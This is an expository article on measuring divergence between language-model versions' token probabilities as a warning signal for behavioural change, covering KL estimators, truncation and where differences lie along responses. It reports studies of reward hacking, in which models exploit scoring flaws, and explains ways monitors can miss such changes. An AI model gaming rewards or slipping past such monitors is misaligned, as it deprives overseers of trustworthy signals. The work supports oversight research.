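# Divergence between token probability distributions as a signal of behavioural change in language models

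## Token probabilities and why they can change before the text does

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The text shows only the token that was chosen, so the probabilities can change while the text stays the same. Further training can change them, as can an unannounced update by the company that runs the model. Researchers measure these changes by comparing the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same text. They usually use the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two versions' probabilities over text sampled from one of them. Developers and auditors would like to use it as an early warning of misbehaviour. Whether this works depends partly on how probabilities turn into text.

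### From logits to text

For each token $v$ in a vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries, the network outputs a real number of any size, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of $p(v)$, equals its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons between model versions use log-probabilities rather than raw logits.

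A toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −4.6, which give probabilities of 73.0%, 26.9% and 0.1%. Suppose the third token begins an answer the developer does not want. If training raises its logit to −2.3, the probabilities become 72.4%, 26.6% and 1.0%.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature shifts probability towards the leading tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. Many deployed systems also truncate the distribution, drawing only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. In the toy case, truncation removes the unwanted token both before and after training.

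The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities add up:

$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Small changes in token log-probabilities add up over a text. If the probability of each of 50 tokens falls from 90% to 80%, their joint log-probability falls from −5.3 to −11.2. The text becomes about 360 times less likely, although no single token looks odd.

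An evaluator can measure a text's probability without generating it, by feeding the finished text to the model and reading off the probability of each token. This takes a single pass through the network, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) considers passages so improbable that a 95% chance of generating one would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, yet scoring still gives their exact probabilities. Scoring can also compare versions of a model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) scored one harmful reply under several versions of a Qwen model. The base model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code gave the reply similar probabilities, well above what the safety-trained version gave it. A single reply is only an illustration, but the comparison didn't depend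 on any version happening to generate it.

People who can query a model only through an API usually see few or none of its token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, return log-probabilities. Those endpoints return only the 5 to 20 highest, so a token with a probability of 0.1% may well be left out.

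### What a shift runs along

During training, a shift happens over successive steps, and it can be measured by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save along the way. For a model behind a commercial interface, the shift happens over calendar time. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. A shift can also happen from one token to the next within a single response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for abrupt changes in the distribution over final outcomes, and for single tokens whose replacement would lead to a different outcome.

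Experimenters can also keep the model fixed and vary the prompt or a sampling setting. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) borrow the idea of a control parameter from physics and look for values at which the output distribution changes quickly. They asked the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct whether an integer was larger than 42, and varied the integer. The distribution of answers changed sharply around 42 and hardly anywhere else. With a small model, Pythia 70M, and one fixed prompt, they varied the temperature instead and found two transitions, near 0.02 and near 0.5. The output was almost deterministic below the first and close to random above the second.

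How useful an early alarm is depends on which of these axes it comes from. An alarm 200 tokens before a failure gives a program a moment to halt the response, while one 200 training steps before a failure may give people time to inspect the run. Temperature is not a measure of time, so a sharp change along it shows where behaviour differs but does not by itself warn of a later failure.

### Why the probabilities can move first

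Any one output either shows a behaviour or does not, while the probability behind it is continuous. Jones and colleagues build their forecasts on this difference. If an answer has probability $p$ and a tester draws $n$ independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the probability of an unwanted answer rises from 0.1% to 1%. The chance that a batch of 100 samples contains the answer at least once rises from 9.5% to 63%, so a tester still has a better than one in three chance of not seeing it. A tester who does see it can't be sure the probability has changed, since about one batch in ten would have contained it at the old rate. The log-probability rises from −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would rise by the same amount if the probability went from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, but 99.9%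 of batches would then not contain the answer.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked that scoring and sampling agree. They had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations from the opening of each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The rate at which the original text appeared matched the rate the formula gives from one scoring query.

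That check concerned exact texts, but an unwanted answer can usually be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how likely a model was to give dangerous chemical instructions. Computing the probability of one specific harmful sentence took little compute, but that probability may not reflect the chance of useful instructions in other wording. Computing the probability of a single keyword took equally little compute and covered more harmful replies, but it assumed that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling many replies and checking each for the keyword came closest to measuring the likelihood of dangerous instructions, but took the most compute.

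In the toy example, the behaviour changes along with the probability, because users get ten times as many unwanted answers. A tester who samples only a few answers may not see the change, but larger samples make it easier to detect. About 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching an answer that occurs once in a thousand. Under ordinary sampling, a probability measurement therefore detects the change earlier than small tests do, and this advantage shrinks as the tests grow.

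With greedy decoding, the behaviour itself changes later than the probabilities. With the other two logits unchanged, the unwanted token would have to climb from 0.1% to 42% before it overtook the leading one. Until then the model prints the same text on every run, so repeating the run doesn't reveal the change. Hayes and colleagues give a real case with Pythia 12B. The model's greedy continuation of a training passage matched the original for 36 tokens. At the next position the right token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the text never returned to the original. If the model had chosen the right token there, every later token of the original would have ranked first. A sampler restricted to the 40 most probable tokens reproduces the whole passage with probability 16.2%, about one attempt in six, but a greedy test would count the passage as not reproduced.

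A single token can have this much effect because every later token depends on it. *Leak@k* (2025) describes the same effect in models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information. Once the first sensitive token appeared, the model's confidence in the next ones rose steeply. Most evaluations of unlearning nonetheless use greedy decoding because it is reproducible. Greedy decoding can also understate harm in safety tests. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared it with sampling on harmful prompts, and average toxicity was significantly higher under sampling for every model tested.

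A model can also have an ability that doesn't yet appear in its decoded text. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) tested four small models on two tasks that were hard for them, drawing 1, 100 or 10,000 answers per question and counting a question as passed if at least one answer was right. With enough samples, the models passed most questions. Some of those passes must be lucky guesses, but the result is consistent with models giving correct answers a low probability well before a single decoded answer is correct.

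If the gap between the probabilities of two rival answers closes at a regular pace, one could predict when the model will switch from one to the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds between two personas as the sum of a term that grows with the number of examples in the prompt and a term proportional to the strength of steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations. The behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero, and the predicted number of examples at the switch correlated with the observed number at 0.97. This result is encouraging for early warning, but the log-odds had a simple, known form as the number of examples grew, and a training run may not have one.

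### Change, transition and warning

"Something changed", "behaviour has changed" and "behaviour is about to change" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Token probabilities are very good for detecting that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open models using only the letter "x" as the prompt and one token of output. Their test doesn't identify the cause, though, so either retraining or a provider's switch to different graphics processors can trigger it. Large changes in the probabilities can also be temporary. At three points in the training of Pythia, Arnold and colleagues saw the output distribution on short prompts jump at one checkpoint and return almost to where it had been at the next. They do not count these jumps as transitions between phases of behaviour.

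A behavioural transition is a rapid change in what a model does. To claim one, an evaluator has to measure the behaviour and identify its onset, the point where the new behaviour began, using a rule fixed in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning (training that rewards sampled answers according to their score) exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It puts the onset at the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers exploit such flaws. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that get stuck repeating themselves, and puts the onset at the first token of the first loop.

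An alarm at or after the onset of a behavioural change is a detection, and an alarm before it is an early warning. The lead time is the number of steps, hours or tokens from the alarm to the onset. De Negri and colleagues found that a monitor can separate failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly and still give no early warning. This happened with rules that used only the model's confidence in its own tokens. Their median first alarm came hundreds of tokens into the failure, because confidence rises only once the text has begun to repeat.

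Lead time also depends on where the evaluator sets the onset, which De Negri and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that hacking passes 5% of answers at step 120 of a training run and 50% at step 200, and that a monitor fires at step 130. The monitor is 70 steps early if onset is set at 50% of answers, but 10 steps late if it is set at 5%.

Dating the onset late adds just as much to the apparent warning time from plain sampling. At step 120 in this invented run, 100 sampled answers would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one hack, so a tester who read them would have raised the alarm 10 steps before the monitor did. Reinforcement learning already generates such samples during training. The runs that Deng and colleagues collected average roughly 250 answers per step, enough to include at least one hack about nine times in ten when the hacking rate is 1%, though a detector must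 still recognise it. An early sign of hacking, however it is obtained, does not determine when the onset will come. In their experiments, some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the halfway mark, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps.

The evidence therefore needs to show whether the measurement gives usable warning that sampling the behaviour with little compute would not. The warning must come before the onset, leave enough time to act, and not depend on a method that constantly raises alarms about models that are fine. Such warning is most likely for behaviours too rare to sample. EleutherAI, an open research group, studies this case in its post *reward hacking indicators*. Its method starts the model off with the first few tokens of reasoning that leads towards an exploit. It then combines the log-probability of that opening with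 how often the model goes on to hack, to estimate hacking rates far too low for direct sampling to detect. One of EleutherAI's two main aims was to test whether changes in that estimate are predictive.

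## Computing the divergence between two versions of a model

At each position in a text, two versions of a model assign two sets of probabilities to the same vocabulary. A divergence condenses the difference between the two sets into one number. Below, $p$ is the reference model (the earlier or trusted version) and $q$ is the later one. The KL divergence has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

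For a reference model with token distribution $p$ and a later version with distribution $q$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ are both zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they weight the log-ratios differently. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ becomes large when the later model has nearly stopped using a token that the reference model uses often, such as the first word of a refusal, so a monitor for the loss of old behaviour would normally use it. A monitor for new behaviour would normally use $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which becomes large when the later model often uses a token that the reference model almost never uses, and is infinite if the reference probability of that token is exactly zero.

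The same asymmetry arises when statisticians fit a simple distribution to a complicated one. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a target with two peaks. Minimising the KL divergence weighted by the target can centre the fit on implausible values between the peaks, while minimising the divergence weighted by the fit tends to make the fit more concentrated.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the direction by comparing each version with the average of the two, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

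$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, because $m(v)$ is always at least half of $p(v)$ and half of $q(v)$. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two versions give to any one event $A$, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_A|p(A)-q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

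Total variation distance is the easiest of these measures to connect to behaviour. The probability of any event, such as the next token beginning a refusal, can differ between the two versions by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of the same kind from the KL divergence.

### Three tokens, four measures

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities $p=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ and the later model gives them $q=(0.80,\,0.10,\,0.10)$. The third token is ten times as likely under the later model. The first token is still the most probable, so greedy decoding selects it with either model.

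The table lists the four measures for this case and for a variant in which the reference model assigns the second token a probability of 9.99% and the third 0.01%.

| Measure | Third token rises from 1% to 10% | Third token rises from 0.01% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.147 | 0.597 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |

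Total variation is the same in both columns because the first token loses ten percentage points in each. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ quadruples because it depends on how small a probability the reference model gave the new token. This makes it well suited to finding behaviour that used to be extremely rare, but also very sensitive to errors in very small reference probabilities.

The individual terms show why the direction matters. In $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the third token contributes 0.230 nats, which is more than the total because the first token's term is negative. In $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the third token contributes −0.023 nats, so the growth of the new behaviour slightly lowers the divergence. Nearly all of the 0.073 nats in this direction come from the decline of the previously most likely token.

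### From one token to a whole text

Because log-probabilities add up over a text, the log-ratio between two models is a sum as well. Averaging that sum over texts from the later model gives the chain rule for KL divergence. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two models' distributions over whole texts and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

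The later model writes many texts. For each text, an evaluator computes the next-token divergence at every position and adds up the values. The evaluator then averages these totals over all the texts. If the three-token example recurred at each of 100 positions, the total would be 14.7 nats. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence do not add up this way. Both have an upper bound, which they approach over long texts even when the distribution at each position has changed only slightly, so researchers usually report them position by position.

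The formula averages over infinitely many possible texts, so in practice the evaluator has to sample. At each position of a sampled text, the evaluator can compute the next-token divergence exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this adds little computation, since both models produce the full list of probabilities anyway. But storing the probabilities can be a problem. A response of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries gives 50 million probabilities per model, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. Training code therefore often keeps only the log-probability of each sampled token and estimates the divergence from those.

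### Estimates from sampled tokens

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the estimators that most training code still uses. Draw $x$ from $q$ and let $r=p(x)/q(x)$. Then

$$k_1=-\log r\qquad\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r$$

The first is just the log-ratio of the sampled token or text. The second adds $r-1$, which averages to zero over samples from $q$, so both estimators average to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Since $\log r$ is never larger than $r-1$, $k_3$ is never negative. For the three tokens above, the values are:

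| Token | Probability under $q$ | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 1.125 | −0.118 | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 1.403 |
| Average under $q$ | | | 0.147 | 0.147 |

Four draws in five give a negative $k_1$, although the true divergence is positive. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.72 for $k_1$ and 0.42 for $k_3$. Schulman found a much bigger difference between the two estimators when he compared two nearly identical normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. When he moved the distributions apart until the divergence was 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, so $k_3$ had lost most of its advantage.

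$k_3$ is never negative, but it still gives no information about tokens missing from the sample. In 35% of samples of ten draws, the third token does not appear. The average $k_3$ in those samples is around 0.007, so the model appears to have hardly changed. The average $k_1$ is usually negative.

The more serious problem with $k_3$ comes from tokens whose probability has fallen almost to zero in the later model. If a token falls from 9% to 0.01%, then $r=900$ and $k_3=892$. The later model produces that token on average once in 10,000 draws, so most samples of 1,000 don't include it and give an estimate that is slightly too low, while a sample that includes it once gives an estimate about 0.9 nats too high.

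Amini and colleagues found that $k_3$ varied far more than $k_1$ when they compared two GPT-2 models. One wrote film reviews, and the other was the same model fine-tuned to write positive ones. They estimated the divergence over whole reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. From one sample per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large spread came from rare samples of negative reviews, which were quite likely under the original model but not under the fine-tuned one. In theory $k_3$ has no bias, and they attribute its low average to numerical instability in computing such large ratios. Summing exactly over the vocabulary at each position gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

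Exact summation can have a higher variance than $k_1$, although they claimed a proof that it never does. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. Replacing each token's log-ratio with its exact average removes the randomness of that token. But the terms of one text are correlated, and the randomness at one position sometimes cancels a difference at later ones, so removing it can raise the total variance. Across eight pairs of models and 4,096 prompts, $k_1$ had the lower variance on 1.5% of prompts overall and on 12.3% for one model, Tülu-3. A correction that mixes the two estimators with a fitted weight removed most of the extra variance.

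On average, exact summation was still better for every pair of models, and its advantage was largest when the two models were close. For successive versions of a Gemma-2 model, using it was equivalent to taking 9 to 17 times as many samples. A monitor comparing neighbouring checkpoints is in the same situation, so exact summation is the better choice whenever the full probabilities of both models are available.

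Training code also uses these estimators as a penalty to keep a model near its reference, so their gradients matter as well as their values. *KDRL* (2025) points out that $k_3$ has an unbiased value but a biased gradient. The reverse is true of $k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, a third estimator from Schulman's post, which has a biased value and an unbiased gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also finds that the gradient of $k_3$ is biased. A biased gradient affects how training changes the model, but it does not distort a divergence measured only for monitoring.

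### What to compare with what

The divergence also depends on several choices the evaluator makes, so two teams reporting "the KL" of the same run can get values that differ by orders of magnitude.

The first choice is which reference model to use. Comparing against a fixed reference, such as the model at the start of the run, detects slow drift, but the divergence also includes every intended change, so late in training it may be large for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of concern. Comparing against the previous checkpoint isolates what has just changed, but detects drift poorly. Schulman notes that divergences of this family behave like a squared distance when the two distributions are close, so a step a tenth as long gives about a hundredth of the divergence. If the three-token model moves from $p$ to $q$ in ten equal steps, a direct comparison of the end points gives 0.147 nats. The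 largest single step measures only 0.003 nats and all ten add up to about 0.01, so an alarm set at 0.01 nats per checkpoint would never go off.

The reference can be a model prompted to behave as its developers want, rather than an earlier version. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three versions of Qwen3-0.6B with the base model given a safety prompt. The divergence then measures how far each version is from the desired behaviour, which may be more useful than its distance from the original model.

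The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ must be computed on text sampled from $q$. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the average of $k_3$ on tokens from any other source estimates neither direction of the KL divergence, although it remains non-negative and so looks plausible on a chart. This mistake is easy to make in reinforcement learning, where a slightly older copy of the model has often generated the text. Reweighting each text by how much more likely it is under the current model than under the older copy removes the bias, but as *A Comedy of Estimators* notes, these weights vary so much for long texts that the estimate becomes very noisy.

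Exact summation over the vocabulary counts an unwanted token at whatever probability it has, even if the token never appears in the text. The text must still include the contexts where the models differ. If a new behaviour begins only after a certain step in the reasoning, and the reference model never takes that step, then scoring the reference model's text will show almost no divergence. Text from the later model will contain the step, but that text changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a rise in the divergence can come from new probabilities or from new contexts. A fixed set of texts keeps the contexts constant, but the average along those texts is no longer the divergence in the chain rule, and works best as an index for comparing checkpoints.

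Prompts matter just as much. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, averages the next-token divergence from the base model at each position $k$ over all the responses $D_k$ in a test set:

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

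Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before that training. The divergence was high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed very low on general prompts. Someone who monitored only general prompts would therefore have concluded that training had hardly changed the model.

Prompts aimed at a behaviour require the evaluator to know which behaviour to look for. Neutral prompts avoid this requirement and can be sensitive enough to show that a model has changed, as Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter prompt did, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular behaviour. An evaluator can use both kinds, as long as they report the results for each separately. If only one prompt in a hundred touches the behaviour, averaging over the whole set shrinks that prompt's signal a hundredfold.

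An evaluator who knows what the unwanted answer looks like can track the log-probability of that answer instead of the full distribution. In the three-token example, the third token's log-probability rises by 2.3 nats, which is sixteen times $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The sign of this change shows whether the token has become more or less likely, whereas a divergence has no sign and would be the same if the third token were a harmless "Well". Tracking one answer can miss other wordings, as with Jones and colleagues' chemical instructions. Tracking the full divergence as well takes almost no extra computation, since one pass over the text yields both. A rise in the target's log-probability is evidence about the behaviour, while a rise in the divergence with no change in the target suggests that something else has changed.

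### Averaging over positions

The remaining choice is which positions to count. Most software averages over all of them by default. If the divergence is 2 nats at one position in a 500-token response and zero everywhere else, the average is 0.004 nats per token.

Two nats is a large change for one token. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ reaches this value when a token's probability rises from 1% in the reference model to 58% in the later model, so the later model chooses more often than not a token that the reference model chose once in a hundred times. If the other positions in a 500-token response are unchanged, the average divergence is 0.004 nats per token. A trivial change can produce the same average. If the reference model chose between two synonyms at even odds and the later model prefers one by 54.5% to 45.5%, the divergence at that position is also 0.004 nats, and a response with a shift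 of this size at every position has the same average.

The sum over positions, which the chain rule requires, still shows the 2 nats in this response but cannot separate the two cases either. To separate them, the evaluator has to keep the individual values and look at the maximum, a high percentile, or the number of positions above a threshold. The maximum over many positions is sensitive to noise, and served log-probabilities vary somewhat between requests even when the model is unchanged.

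A divergence threshold that works for describing finished models can be far too high for an early warning. *Rebellious Student* (2026), on reinforcement learning for mathematics, counts a position as highly divergent when the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds 0.1. That is a sensible cut-off for finding places where the model now prefers another token. The three-token example, at 0.023, falls well below it. The third token's probability would have to rise from 1% to about 30%, with the other two shrinking in proportion, for the divergence to exceed 0.1.

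### Where along a response the models differ

Averaging over positions can mislead because fine-tuning changes some positions much more than others, as every study of this has found. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, only 5 to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third, and most of these were stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank" or parts of safety disclaimers. The KL divergence was highest at the start of the response and declined along it. They concluded that this kind of fine-tuning is largely superficial.

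Ranks understate the change. The three-token example would count as unshifted, because its first token is the most probable in both models. The decline along the response also has a simple cause that has little to do with how deeply training changed the model. The distribution at each position is conditioned on the preceding text, and after a few tokens that text is the beginning of a polite assistant's answer, which a base model can continue well. Much of the difference between the two models is in whether they start such an answer at all, and in the chain-rule decomposition this difference appears at the first positions.

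*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the divergence on text that the safety-trained model would not have written. Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, and compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models along those answers. The divergence was again much higher over the first few tokens than later on, even though every position lay inside a harmful answer, where safety training would be expected to change the model's predictions. They suggest that training rarely covers such contexts, because people don't write examples in which an assistant begins to comply and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal never generates them.

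Work from 2026 shows that the position of the divergence within a response depends on the training, so a monitor can't always rely on the first few tokens. The model in *SAVeR$^2$* differed from its base throughout its responses to safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision token, and then its answer. The divergence between the model before and after training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded out afterwards. A monitor limited to the first five tokens would have missed the peak. The same may well be true of other models that reason before they answer, because their decisions come late.

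The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. The team worked mainly with Qwen2.5-32B, trained with either DAPO or the more restrictive SimpleRL. They took the trained models' responses to competition mathematics problems and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses were much less regular, with isolated peaks anywhere.

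After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the same base model showed higher divergence across the whole response, though still highest near the beginning. Using Lin and colleagues' ranks, *The Imitation Game* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did. The average divergence per token will therefore tend to be larger after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, regardless of any change in behaviour.

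The isolated peaks in divergence have a large effect on accuracy. The Qwen Pilot Team had the base model write solutions, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. In the opposite experiment, the trained model wrote the solutions, and substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered accuracy from 26% to about 8%. DAPO had produced a larger gain and required more replacements, with about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raising accuracy from 8% to over 44%.

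Because these experiments are interventions, they support a stronger conclusion than a correlation would, namely that the trained model's gains depend on a small share of its token choices. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, and no single token was decisive. The substituted tokens were mostly plausible to a human reader, so inspecting the text at those positions would not have revealed much. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that changes to reasoning may be less superficial than Lin and colleagues' results suggest.

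A token can have high divergence without being important. *EOPSA* (2026) classified by meaning the tokens on which a student model diverged most from its safety-minded teacher. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total KL divergence; the rest came from function words and other tokens with no bearing on safety. Position also confounds such comparisons. If divergence is high at the start of responses, words that usually appear there will show high divergence too. *Reducing the Safety Tax* corrects for this by subtracting the average divergence at each position, so that what remains can be attributed to the word itself.

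### Measuring only the first token

For some tasks, an evaluator can compare the two versions' distributions over the first token alone. When a model answers a factual question in a word or two, the first token largely determines whether the answer is right, so the evaluator needs only one pass per prompt through each version and no generated text.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, used this approach with LLaMA-3-8B. They fine-tuned it on different numbers of factual questions and compared its probabilities for the first token of an answer with those of the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model often gave a high probability to filler such as "the", which fine-tuning removed, and including this change of format in the comparison would have obscured any change in factual knowledge. They therefore took the ten tokens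 with the highest logits in the fine-tuned model, found the logits of the same tokens in the pre-trained model, applied the softmax to each set of ten separately, and computed the KL divergence from the fine-tuned to the pre-trained probabilities.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose the pre-trained model gives "the" 60%, "Paris" 36% and "Lyon" 4%, while the fine-tuned model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and "the" is not in its top ten. The full $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.92 nats. If "the" is removed, the pre-trained probabilities renormalise to 90% and 10%, and the divergence is zero. Zero is the right result for a study of what the model knows. But the procedure ignores any token that has dropped out of the fine-tuned model's top ten, so a safety monitor that used it could miss the loss of a token that begins a refusal.

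The divergence was high after training on 60 examples, lower at around 240, and rose again with more data, most steeply when the examples were facts that the pre-trained model hardly knew. Accuracy was best at about 240 examples and fell as the divergence rose again. Ye and colleagues attribute the high initial value to unstable training on too little data. An alarm with a fixed threshold could have gone off at 60 examples, even though accuracy was still going to improve with more data. The researchers measured the divergence only on questions that the pre-trained model usually got right, where moving away from that model's predictions was unlikely to help, so the link between divergence and lost accuracy may be weaker on other questions.

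### Truncated output and different tokenisers

Outside a laboratory, the evaluator often receives probabilities for only the top few tokens at each position. Rescaling these to add up to one is the simplest remedy, but it can hide the change that the monitor is meant to detect. With only the first two tokens of the three-token example, rescaling would give roughly (0.909, 0.091) and (0.889, 0.111), and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ would drop from 0.147 to 0.002 nats.

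It is better to keep the original probabilities and group all the missing tokens into one extra category, "other". Merging tokens cannot raise a KL divergence, so the result is never higher than the true value. In this example it is exact, because only one token is missing. This method requires both lists to contain the same tokens. If a token appears in only one list, the evaluator knows only that its probability in the other version is no higher than the lowest one listed there.

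With access to the models themselves, an evaluator can also estimate the contribution of the less likely tokens, which a truncated sum leaves out. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums exactly over the top tokens and estimates the rest from one token sampled outside that set. On average, the total equals the full divergence.

Truncating at a fixed share of the probability can also make the KL divergence infinite. With a 95% cut-off, a sampler would keep two tokens for $p$ and all three for $q$. The third token then has a reference probability of zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.037. This is one reason the Qwen Pilot Team chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, along with its symmetry and upper limit. They truncated the probabilities as the sampler did, to measure differences that could affect the generated text, and their findings held under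 other cut-offs. This truncation is a drawback for early warning, because an unwanted token that is becoming more likely doesn't count until it enters the sampler's set.

How much truncation hides depends on whether the new behaviour uses tokens that the reference model already ranked highly. At the positions where reinforcement learning had changed Qwen2.5-32B most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. *Rebellious Student* likewise found that GRPO mostly re-weights the base model's most likely tokens. A list of 20 tokens would cover most such changes, but it would help much less with behaviour that the reference model almost never showed.

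Computing the divergence assumes that both versions divide text into tokens in the same way. Amini and colleagues define the KL divergence only for models over a common alphabet. Checkpoints of one training run normally meet that condition, but a provider that replaces a model may also replace its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. One version might then treat "unable" as one token and the other as two, so the versions would have no shared list of next tokens to compare. Even a single added token can make the divergence infinite, because its reference probability is zero.

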